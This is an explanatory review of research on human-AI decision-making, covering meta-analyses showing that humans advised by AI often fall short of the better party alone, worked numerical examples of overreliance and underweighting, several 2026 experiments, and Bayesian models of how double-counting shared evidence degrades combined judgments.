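# Why human-AI teams fail to combine what each side knows

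## What it means to combine human and AI information

People increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help them make decisions, such as diagnosing a patient or assessing credit risk. This is appealing largely because the person and the system have different information. Suppose a physician and an AI system both examine a patient's X-ray. The system has learned from a large number of earlier X-rays and picks up patterns in the pixels that a person could easily miss. The physician has talked with the patient and knows the medical history, which the system never receives. Each has relevant information that the other lacks, called *complementary information*, and a diagnosis that draws on both should be better than one either would make alone. But *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average,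 people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

An ideal reasoner would know exactly how the truth, their own evidence and the AI's output are related, so they would use the output where it helped and ignore it elsewhere. Access to AI could therefore never make their decisions worse, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) sets out. They also could not do worse than the AI, since they could always copy it. Any shortfall against that standard must come from how actual people and systems exchange and use information.

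### Differences in information and differences in skill

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons a physician and an AI system can reach different answers. They may have different information, as when only the physician knows the patient's history. They may also process the same information differently. In the same image, the software may detect a faint variation in brightness while the physician reasons about what could have caused the shadow. These differences can cause different problems when the two work together. A physician can share a fact in a sentence, but may not think to mention it. Nobody can share the ability to detect faint shadows that way, so a colleague can only learn when to rely on it.

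To study differences in information, Hemmer and colleagues asked 101 people to estimate the prices of 15 houses before and after seeing an AI estimate. The AI used the address, the number of rooms and the floor area. About half of the participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI lacked. Working alone, people had an average error of about $251,000 without photographs and $201,000 with them. After seeing the AI's estimate, their errors fell to $160,000 and $148,000, compared with $163,000 for the AI alone. Only the group with photographs beat the AI by a statistically significant margin. Choosing the closer of the human and AI estimates for every house would have cut the AI's error by about $62,000, but that group cut it by only $15,000.

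To study differences in skill, the same researchers had people classify distorted pictures with one of two AI systems, both of which saw only what the people saw. Each system erred on 27 percent of the test pictures, but they differed in which pictures they got wrong, because the researchers had trained one to do well on pictures that people find hard. People erred on 25 percent of the pictures when they worked with the ordinary system and on 15 percent when they worked with the specially trained one.

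### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a combination counts as a success depends on the comparison. *Augmentation* means that the human with AI outperforms the human alone, even if the AI alone would do better. *Synergy* means that the human and AI together outperform both the human alone and the AI alone. (Many papers call this "complementarity" or "complementary team performance".) A hospital that must leave every diagnosis to a physician may reasonably settle for augmentation, but for a hospital that can choose who decides, accuracy justifies using both only if they achieve synergy.

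Studies do not always make clear what they compare human-AI teams with. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits for human-AI teams but defined effectiveness inconsistently, so a reported benefit means little unless the reader knows the baseline. The studies do tend to examine the same arrangement, *AI-as-advisor*, in which the AI recommends and a human makes the final decision.

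### A worked example

Suppose a physician and an AI system separately judge whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture, answering yes or no. The physician gets 70 right and the AI gets 80 right. Both are right on 58 cases, only the physician on 12, only the AI on 22, and neither on 8. Someone who could always pick the right answer when the two disagree would get 58 + 12 + 22 = 92 right.

Now the physician sees the AI's answers and makes the final decision. The physician changes nothing where the two agree, so only the 34 disagreements can change the physician's score. The physician adopts the AI's answer on 7 of the 22 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own answer on 10 of the 12 cases where only they are right. Adding the 58 cases both get right, the team scores 58 + 7 + 10 = 75. This is augmentation, because the physician alone scored 70, but not synergy, because the AI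 alone would have scored 80.

The figures are invented, but real ones can look much the same. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) re-examined seven sets of clinical data in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* In one set, medical professionals judged short endoscopy videos for possible bleeding, first unaided and then with the output of a simulated AI system. The table shows their judgments, scaled to 100, beside the example.

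| Who is right at first | Example: cases | Example: right in the end | Endoscopy: cases per 100 | Endoscopy: right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | 58 | 64 | 63 |
| Only the human | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Only the AI | 22 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 100 | 78 |

The physician in the example makes two opposite mistakes. In 2 cases, they give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. This is *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong AI input when one's own judgment would have been right. Far more often, they reject the AI's answer when it is right. The AI is right in 22 of the 34 disagreements, yet the physician follows it in only 9. This is *underweighting* (some papers call it automation neglect), which means giving the AI's input less influence than its accuracy warrants.

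*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separately measures the losses from following the AI too rarely and from following it on the wrong cases. The method is to calculate how the physician would have scored by adopting the AI's answer the same number of times, but on the best possible cases. Nine well-chosen adoptions would have given 58 + 9 + 12 = 79. The hindsight score was 92, so the physician lost 13 cases by following the AI too rarely and another 4 by following it on the wrong ones. Even with perfect choices about when to follow the AI, a physician this reluctant would have scored below it.

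The pair's score can also be calculated by starting with the AI's 80 correct cases, adding one each time the physician rightly overrules the AI, and subtracting one each time they wrongly overrule it. The physician overruled it 25 times and was right 10 times, which gives 80 + 10 − 15 = 75. The pair reaches synergy only if more than half of the overrulings are right. Campagner and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient in yes-or-no tasks where the AI is the more accurate party and the final decision always follows an answer they agree on. In the endoscopy data, about 39 percent of the overrulings were right.

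The possible gain from combining human and AI answers depends on how much their errors overlap. If the physician still scores 70 and the AI 80, but the AI fails only on cases that the physician also gets wrong, even a perfect choice between their answers yields 80. If the two never fail on the same case, perfect choice yields 100. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) treats the correlation between human and AI errors as a key factor, and shows that a decision-maker can guarantee an improvement when the correlation is negative. A team may therefore fail to reach synergy either because the human used the AI badly or because there was never anything to gain, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) points out.

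The 92 can be too high a benchmark because it is calculated in hindsight. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, argue for scoring people against the best anyone could have done with the information available at the time. If nothing in the image, the history or the AI's output gives any clue to which answer is right, the best policy is to follow the AI every time and score 80. In another respect 92 is too low, because it counts only choices between two finished answers. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no tumour. By combining the patient's history with the region of the scan that drove the AI's output, the two might diagnose a benign tumour, which neither had proposed.

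### Where integration can fail

Complementary information can drop out at several points on its way into a decision.

Information that only one side holds may never be shared. A physician may not mention an old injury, or the software may have no way to enter it. People often do not realise that they have anything to add. Workers at child-maltreatment hotlines hear a caller's account while the AI draws on administrative records, and *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) cites field research in which people were often unaware of which information only they had. Accuracy scores cannot detect this failure, because the answer can be equally wrong whether a fact went unmentioned or was mentioned and ignored. Researchers can detect it in an experiment by controlling who receives which fact and recording the discussion. They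 do this in hidden-profile tasks, where a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that its members hold separately. Guo and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical method that provides some of this evidence from ordinary records. They predict the truth from people's decisions alone, then from the decisions plus another piece of information. If the second prediction is better, the decisions had not fully used that information, though the method does not reveal why.

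Information may also arrive at the wrong time, say after the physician has settled on a diagnosis, or so early that they never form a view of their own. This is a form of *coordination friction*, a loss caused by how and when the parties exchange input and divide the work rather than by what they know. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) treats coordination as a challenge separate from trust, and notes that in human groups, people who have to wait for a turn to speak forget some ideas or never raise them. Experiments can isolate timing by keeping the advice the same and changing when it appears. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people comparing faces saw the AI's advice either together with the task or separately from it. To study the division of work, researchers can replace a team member with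 a machine. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, a laboratory experiment with teams playing a Nintendo game, team performance fell when an automated player replaced a human, even though the AI was the better player.

People may discount input that arrives in good time because of its source, out of distrust or prejudice, which are easy to confuse. *Distrust* is a low estimate of the AI's reliability, which may or may not be justified. *Prejudice* means that people respond worse to the same input or behaviour because they have heard that it comes from a machine. A physician who ignores an AI system after watching it miss several fractures distrusts it, but if the physician would have taken the same advice from a colleague with the same record, that is prejudice. To test for prejudice, researchers can give two groups identical input and tell one that it came from a person and the other that it came from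 a machine. A difference between the groups may still only reflect a belief that machines perform worse, so the researchers must also measure that belief or hold it fixed. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that players who knew they faced an algorithm offered less money and cooperated less, although the algorithm tended to play generously. They expected it to be selfish, so a mistaken forecast could explain their behaviour without any ill will towards machines.

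Finally, people may receive the input in time and have no bias against its source, but still weigh it wrongly. Detecting this requires a *provisional judgment*, which is an answer the human records before seeing the AI's, and a standard for how far that answer should move. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), participants judged the direction of moving dots, saw an artificial adviser's judgment and its stated confidence, and then revised their answers. On average, they moved 36 percent of the way towards the advice, compared with a reference value of 50 percent. Errors in weighing persisted in a second experiment where participants were told how accurate they and the adviser were, so ignorance of the track records is an unlikely explanation. A failure to share the advice could not explain the loss either, because the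 advice was always on the screen.

Pooled results and most workplace studies register the total loss from all these failures without showing where it arose.

### Why the human decides, and why that is hard

The human made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. The reasons have little to do with accuracy. Law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, and organisations often prefer to use AI as an advisor because this keeps a person in control. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) observes that it also keeps someone answerable for the result. The person's role is usually narrow. Most systems still have people validate, override or defer to a recommendation, according to *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026).

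That narrow part contains the hardest step, which in the worked example is sorting 34 unlabeled disagreements into the 12 where the physician is right and the 22 where the AI is. The AI's 80 percent accuracy is an average over past cases and does not show whether it is right about this patient. A formula could weigh the two judgments instead. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that synergy is well documented when researchers merge independent human and AI judgments statistically, which suggests that useful information is often there to combine. But letting a formula decide each case takes the final decision away from the human, along with the control and accountability that AI-as-advisor was meant to preserve.

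To defer well, the physician needs some sense of when they are likely to be wrong. That sense can be weak. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* measured it on a scale where zero means that people's confidence is unrelated to whether they are correct, and participants scored 0.09 with human guidance and 0.13 with AI guidance. The physician also needs what Steyvers and Kumar call a mental model of the AI, a set of beliefs about what it does well and badly. People can build one by seeing how cases turn out, but most experiments give them little chance to do so. Berger and colleagues reexamined the 74 papers behind the pooled result and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases without practice. There was tentative evidence of higher synergy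 when participants got such feedback, but none of the 74 papers had varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

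## How often human-AI combinations fall short

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analysis, a statistical method for averaging results across many experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues published one in 2024, covering experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that tested the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of the 5,126 papers they found. Those 74 papers reported 106 experiments, which gave 370 separate comparisons.

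The experiments measured performance on different scales, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that the team scored 2.3 points lower. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

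On average, the combinations performed worse than the better of the human and the AI alone, with an effect size of −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They performed better than the human alone (0.64) and better than whichever of the two was worse (1.14). The average therefore shows augmentation without synergy. A typical combination performed better than one member alone but worse than the other, as the physician and the AI did in the worked example.

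Falling short was common but far from universal. Among the 315 comparisons that used decision tasks scored by accuracy, 175 came out below the better party and 140 came out above it. (These counts include differences small enough to be chance.)

### Where combinations gained and lost

Vaccaro and colleagues then looked for moderators, which are features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects.

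| Feature of the experiment | Comparisons | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision task | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation task | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| AI confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
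| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

In decision tasks, people chose among fixed options or gave a number. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text. Results differed between the two kinds of task by a statistically significant amount, but the gain in creation tasks was not distinguishable from zero. Explanations and displayed confidence made no significant difference, although researchers had put much of their effort into these features.

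Results differed most according to whether the person or the AI was better alone. An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong shows this pattern well because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81 percent alone, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

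Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but part of the contrast arises because the baseline changes from the person's score to the AI's when the AI is better. A person who adopts some of a better AI's answers without knowing which are right will improve but still score below the AI, which counts as a loss. People in fact improved on their own scores by 0.74 where the AI was better and by 0.40 where it was worse. The gains with a weaker AI are better evidence of this judgment. When every answer is either right or wrong, adopting a weaker adviser's answers at random would lower a person's score, so these people must have followed the AI mainly where it was right.

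The hotel review results may also have a simpler explanation. People correctly told real reviews from fake ones only 55 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. They therefore had little knowledge with which to catch the AI's mistakes, and good judgment about when to trust it could not have made up for that.

### What the average cannot show

The average effect of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or court because the results behind it varied widely. I-squared, which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error, was 97.7 percent. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. Knowing whether the human or the AI was better alone does not remove the problem, since I-squared was still 98.1 percent among the comparisons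 where the AI was better.

The average also describes AI-as-advisor almost exclusively. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance.

None of the moderators covered whether the human knew anything the AI did not, which is a more serious gap for the question of combining information. In a task like judging hotel reviews, both parties get the same text, and the person can add only skill or general knowledge. A loss in such a task is weak evidence about a physician who has talked with the patient. According to Berger and colleagues, Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that some experiments, including several in this meta-analysis, did not give participants enough information to identify the right answer even if they reasoned perfectly. Researchers cannot fairly blame human bias for errors in those experiments.

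Researchers also can't tell from the pooled loss what caused it. Comparing studies helps only a little, because experiments that differ in one feature usually differ in others. To separate the causes, researchers need experiments that isolate one step, such as those on radiologists' errors in weighing AI input, or data on timing, such as a reanalysis of ten datasets.

Average accuracy can also fail to reflect the reason for keeping a person involved. A referee objected in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that high-stakes organisations want human supervision mainly to protect against rare, serious errors. A person who prevents one disaster but adds several trivial mistakes lowers the average. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed and proposed measures that weigh errors by how much harm they do.

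Finally, these results are dated. Most of the experiments used AI that classified or predicted rather than generated text, and 65 of the 370 comparisons used "Wizard of Oz" systems, in which researchers simulate the AI. The average also changed with the year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, though the 2023 figure is not distinguishable from zero.

### The same pattern with generative AI

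Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers, and the analysis updates automatically as new papers appear. The October 26, 2026 run covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

The result was much the same. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of those comparisons, from 54 experiments, also tested the AI alone, and in these the combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to 0.20. More capable AI has evidently not been enough to make combinations outperform the better of the two on average.

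More than nine in ten of the comparisons cannot measure synergy, because they show whether AI helped a person but not whether the person helped the AI. Experiments that test the AI alone may differ from the rest in other ways, so the loss of 0.35 may not hold for all the experiments.

The results for two moderators look different from before. Synergy was higher when the human and the AI handled different parts of the work, and explanations were associated with larger augmentation. The researchers ran many such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they treat both findings as ideas for experiments. The automated extraction may also have introduced errors, although an AI model from a different family rechecked 30 papers and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size.

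### Three experiments from 2026

Combining human and AI answers can gain little over the AI alone even when people don't have to handle its advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that chose between independent human and AI answers. The questions covered knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts and detecting deception. More than 420 members of the public answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. On the 952 test questions, the majority human answer was right 49.9 percent of the time and the AI's answer 68.9 percent. The best rule, which used each side's stated confidence to choose between them, scored 69.3 percent, 0.4 percentage points above the AI alone.

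A perfect choice between the human and AI answers would have gained more, scoring about 78 percent, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions. The rule could not identify those questions because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Distrust and prejudice cannot explain the shortfall, since nobody in this condition saw the AI's answers. The gain of 0.4 points is also uncertain. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5 percent chance of detecting an effect that small.

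Xu and colleagues also tested whether help from the AI would make people more useful on questions where it had low confidence. Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, and their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's 37.7 percent. But they were mostly adopting the AI's correct answers rather than catching its errors. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

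In another condition, the AI broke each question into smaller ones and gave people those it had low confidence in. This raised accuracy by 25 points on long reading passages but did not improve deception detection. For a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model would break down the gardening advice but leave out the question of whether the speaker was deceiving anyone, which people may well have been able to answer.

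A clearer success comes from stock ordering. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom experiment in which 69 participants played a game of ordering a product period by period. They lost sales if they ordered too little and paid for storage if they ordered too much. A conventional algorithm calculated a suggested order from past demand. A large language model (an AI system trained on text) then reviewed that suggestion, along with product descriptions and dates, and made its own recommendation. People who saw the recommendation and its reasoning before deciding earned an average score of 0.534, about 10 percent more than the 0.482 that the language model and algorithm scored without a human. People with only the algorithm scored 0.466.

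The "human alone" in this comparison already had the algorithm's help, so the experiment does not show what an unaided person would have scored. The gain also varied between the game's three products. Baek and colleagues calculated how far the average participant exceeded the better of their own score and the AI's, and the gain was clear for only one product.

An average gain could also arise without anyone benefiting from the combination, if weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it. No participant played the same product both with and without the language model, so the researchers could not check this person by person and compared distributions of scores instead. Suppose 80 percent of people would score at most 0.5 by taking the better of their own result and the AI's, but only 20 percent score at most 0.5 when working with it. Then at least 60 percent must have gained from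 the combination. This reasoning gave minimum shares of 60, 30 and 36 percent for the three products. The two lower figures are weak evidence, because with only about 20 people in each group, chance can produce a gap between two distributions.

According to the game's records, some orders for one product never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit. The language model did not always notice, and people responded by ordering more than it recommended. They also corrected for seasonal demand and sudden jumps in sales. The language model had the same facts and was capable of all these inferences. People helped because their mistakes were partly different from the model's, not because they had information it lacked.

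The timing of human input also mattered. When the language model placed the orders and people could offer guidance only every four periods, the score fell to 0.464, lower than when the model worked alone.

The third experiment concerned default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to check debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. The case files averaged about 55 pages. In half the reviews, students had an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each requirement and linked it to quotations and tables in the file.

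Averaged over the seven requirements, students with the assistant were right 94 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for students without it and 93 percent for the assistant alone. They took about a quarter less time per requirement than unaided students. The improvement over unaided students is statistically solid, which is strong evidence of augmentation. The researchers did not show that the one-point lead over the assistant is more than chance, so there is only weak evidence of synergy. Students sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students would have got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They had up to ten minutes per case, while court attorneys average about four, so busier reviewers might catch fewer mistakes.

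### What the successes have in common

The table lists these results with the hotel and bird cases and the three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis that divided the work in advance. In one, physical therapists commented on an AI's analysis of a patient, and the AI then produced the assessment. In another, an AI decided which images to classify and which to pass to a person. In the third, people edited summaries an AI had drafted.

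| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Who made the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Human |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Human |
| Therapy assessments | 75% | 87% | 93% | AI, after human comments |
| Image sorting | 67% | 75% | 84% | Whichever the AI chose |
| Summaries (out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 | Human |
| Mixed questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | A rule using confidence |
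| Stock ordering (score) | 0.466, with algorithm | 0.482 | 0.534 | Human |
| Default judgments | 88% | 93% | 94% | Human |

A large AI lead makes synergy harder but does not rule it out. People trailed the AI by 18 points on hotel reviews and by 19 on the mixed questions, and neither combination did much better than the AI alone, if at all. The therapists trailed by 12 points but still improved the result. A human lead does not guarantee synergy either. People wrote better summaries than the AI, but the summaries they produced by editing its drafts were worse than those they wrote alone.

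In most of the successes, there was some way to tell which party was likely to be wrong in a given case. A missing shipment is visible in the stock records. A law student can open the cited page and see whether it supports the recommendation. The image-sorting AI had learned to estimate how people would classify each picture, so it could compare its own chance of being right with theirs. For the mixed questions, the rule used only confidence, which was a poor guide to who was right.

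Explanations made no difference in the 2024 analysis, but it recorded only whether participants received one, not what kind. Worledge and colleagues cite evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when they help people check an answer against evidence, but can increase it when they merely describe the AI's reasoning. Averaging the two kinds could hide both effects.

Learning the correct answers afterwards may serve a similar purpose. When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 2024 data, synergy averaged −0.31 in experiments that gave people explanations but not the correct answers, and 0.30 in those that gave both. The positive estimate comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. In the stock-ordering game, people saw each period's demand before placing the next order, so they too could learn when the AI was wrong.

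It is still a hypothesis that ease of checking the AI explains these results, because none of the experiments varied it while keeping everything else the same. Better AI could also weaken the effect. In their clinical data, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a large AI advantage discourages people from correcting the AI. The AI makes fewer errors, but people catch fewer of those that remain.

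## Formal models of how combining information goes wrong

A formal model can isolate one possible cause of poor human-AI performance at a time. The modeller decides what each party knows and which mistake the person makes, then calculates how well the two perform together. The calculation can show that the mistake is enough to reduce performance, but only experiments can test whether people make it.

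The models start from the ideal reasoner described earlier. Extra information cannot hurt this reasoner on average, because they change their answer only when the new information gives another answer a better expected outcome. It can still hurt in a single case, such as when the AI is wrong about a patient whom the physician would have diagnosed correctly.

### What the AI adds

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* defines the value of a signal as the loss it could prevent if someone used it perfectly. To calculate it, take the average loss from the best decision anyone could make knowing nothing about the case, and subtract the average loss from the best decisions with the signal. If H is what the human knows and A is the AI's output, then v(H) is the value of the human's information and v(A,H) is the value of both together. The *marginal value* of the AI's information is the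 difference:

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

The marginal value can be very different from v(A), the value of the AI's output on its own. In the paper's example, a disease affects one person in a thousand. A physician and an AI system each flag 70 percent of sick patients and 1 percent of healthy ones, and their mistakes are independent. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 percent, but two flags raise it to 83.1 percent.

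Suppose that a missed case and a needless treatment are equally bad, and that 100 of 100,000 patients are sick. Treating nobody results in 100 errors. Treating everyone the physician flags leaves only 30 missed cases but adds about 1,000 needless treatments. That is more errors than treating nobody, so the physician's flags are worthless on their own, and so are the AI's. Treating only patients whom both flag leaves 51 missed cases and about 10 needless treatments. The AI's marginal value is therefore about 39 errors prevented per 100,000 patients.

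An AI system that summarises an X-ray may be very useful to someone who cannot read X-rays, yet add almost nothing for a radiologist who has already read that X-ray. A better AI may likewise not help its users much if it has improved mostly at things they already knew.

Actual people may not use the AI's output perfectly. The paper therefore splits the effect of giving someone access to AI into two parts:

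benefit of AI access = v(A|H) − behavioural penalty

The penalty measures how far the person's answers are from those the ideal reasoner would give with the same information. If answers are numerical estimates scored by squared error, the penalty is the average squared difference between the person's answers and the ideal reasoner's. AI access does harm whenever the penalty exceeds the marginal value, even if the AI's output is informative.

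This equation holds for squared error and some related measures, but not for a count of right and wrong decisions, where a mistaken belief matters only if it changes a decision. It also assumes that people working alone make the best possible use of their own information, so it attributes any loss to how they handle the AI's information.

### Counting the same evidence twice

One way to misuse the AI's output is *correlation neglect*, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. The person then counts the shared evidence twice.

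This is easiest to see in log-odds, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. The log-odds of a diagnosis are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it is right and the probability that it is wrong. Zero means the diagnosis has a 50 percent chance of being right, and positive numbers mean it is more likely right than wrong.

Suppose a physician is deciding whether a patient has pneumonia and starts from even odds, which is 0 in natural log-odds. A shadow on the X-ray adds 1.0. The patient's history, with no cough or fever, subtracts 1.5. The correct total is −0.5, or a 38 percent chance of pneumonia. A physician who treats whenever pneumonia is more likely than not would not treat this patient.

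Now an AI system reads the same X-ray, without the history, and reports +1.0. The physician had already seen everything it found, so the total should stay at −0.5. A physician who treats the report as new evidence adds another +1.0 and gets +0.5, or 62 percent. The decision reverses because the X-ray, counted twice, outweighs the history that only the physician knew.

Distrust can offset this mistake. If the physician gives the AI's report a weight of 0.3, the total is 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, or a probability of 45 percent. This estimate is still too high, but it leads to the right decision. Persuading this physician to trust the AI more, without also explaining the overlap, would make the diagnosis worse.

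But no single discount works for every patient. The table shows the original case and three variations, all in log-odds. In the last two, the AI detects everything the physician saw in the X-ray plus a faint sign the physician missed.

| Case | Physician alone | AI's report | Correct total | Report added in full | Report weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | −0.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
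| History worth only −1.2 | −0.2 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| AI sees a further sign of pneumonia | −0.5 | +1.8 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.04 |
| AI sees a sign against pneumonia | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

With the weaker history, even the discounted report reverses a correct decision. In the last row, the AI's report should make the physician less confident of pneumonia. The physician had read the image as +1.0, so if the AI's report of +0.6 reflects the same shadow, it must also reflect something worth −0.4. A physician who treats the report as independent becomes more confident instead.

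Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. If people give the AI any weight, however small, correlation neglect can lead them to a worse decision than they would have made without the AI.

They also prove that underweighting alone cannot do this. By itself, underweighting means that the physician correctly works out what is new in the AI's report but moves only part of the way towards the right answer. In the third row, the physician starts at −0.5 and the new information is worth +0.8, so the ideal reasoner would end at +0.3 and treat the patient. A physician who gives the new information a weight of 0.3 ends at −0.26 and does not treat, just as they would have done without the AI. With a weight of 0.7, they end at +0.06 and treat, as the ideal reasoner would. A partial step can cross the threshold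 for treatment only if the full step would cross it too, so underweighting wastes useful information but leaves the person no worse off than before. Overweighting can leave them worse off, because a step that is too long can cross a threshold that the correct step would not reach.

The proof requires the physician to give their own evidence full weight. Suppose a risky treatment is justified only above +1.0, the physician's own evidence is worth +1.2, and the AI adds new evidence worth +0.2. The correct total is +1.4, so the patient should get the treatment. A physician who gives both half weight gets +0.7 and withholds a treatment they would have given without the AI. This exception matters less for the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied, who gave their own evidence close to full weight but underweighted the AI and neglected the overlap.

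### When double counting does more harm than good

These proofs concern individual cases, and a habit that hurts in some cases may still help on average. To compare the harm with the benefit, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* uses a model with a large pool of small, independent pieces of evidence, or cues, about some quantity. The human has some of the cues, the AI has others, and each side averages its own. *Information overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. The human in this model knows how accurate each average is but treats the two averages as independent.

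Suppose a physician has 9 cues, including two-thirds of the AI's cues. What both parties know about patients in general is worth another 9 cues. The paper's formulas then give these average squared errors, scaled so that someone with no cues has an error of 1.

| AI's cues | Shared with physician | Physician alone | AI alone | Physician with AI | Ideal use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.510 | 0.489 |
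| 9 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.460 | 0.423 |

The physician does worse with the weakest AI's output than without it, even though the output is informative. Only one of the AI's three cues is new, and the output blends it with the other two. The ideal reasoner could still use the output to reduce the error by 0.011. But double counting adds 0.021, so the physician's error rises by 0.010.

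The physician should work alone until this AI has 6 cues, and with the AI until it has about 10. Beyond that, the AI does better alone. The paper finds this pattern at intermediate levels of overlap, which in this example means between one-half and three-quarters.

When the overlap is below one-half, even a weak AI helps, because most of its cues are new to the physician. If the overlap were one-third, the physician with AI would do best until the AI had 18 cues, twice as many as the physician.

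When overlap is high, above three-quarters in this example, having the physician work with the AI is never the best choice. The physician should work alone when the AI has fewer cues, and the AI should decide alone when it has more. The boundary between intermediate and high overlap depends on the physician's expertise, and is higher when the physician's own cues are worth more compared with general knowledge.

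At every level of overlap, a strong enough AI does best alone. The paper concludes that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- People never learn to allow for the overlap. Someone who used both sources perfectly would always do at least as well as the AI alone, as the last column of the table shows.
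- The overlap stays the same as the AI improves. This is roughly true if the AI keeps drawing cues at random from the same large pool. It could change if the AI gained a new kind of sensor, or if physicians spent more of their time on things the AI cannot observe, such as talking with patients.
- The AI can obtain enough cues. With an overlap of one-third, it needs more than 18 to do best alone. If the records available to it contain only 15, it never gets there, however well it uses them.
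- The AI's output is put to perfect use when no human is involved. A real system may be overconfident, or may meet patients unlike those in its training data.
- The cues have normally distributed errors, and the cost of a mistake grows with its square. The exact thresholds need not hold for yes-or-no decisions.

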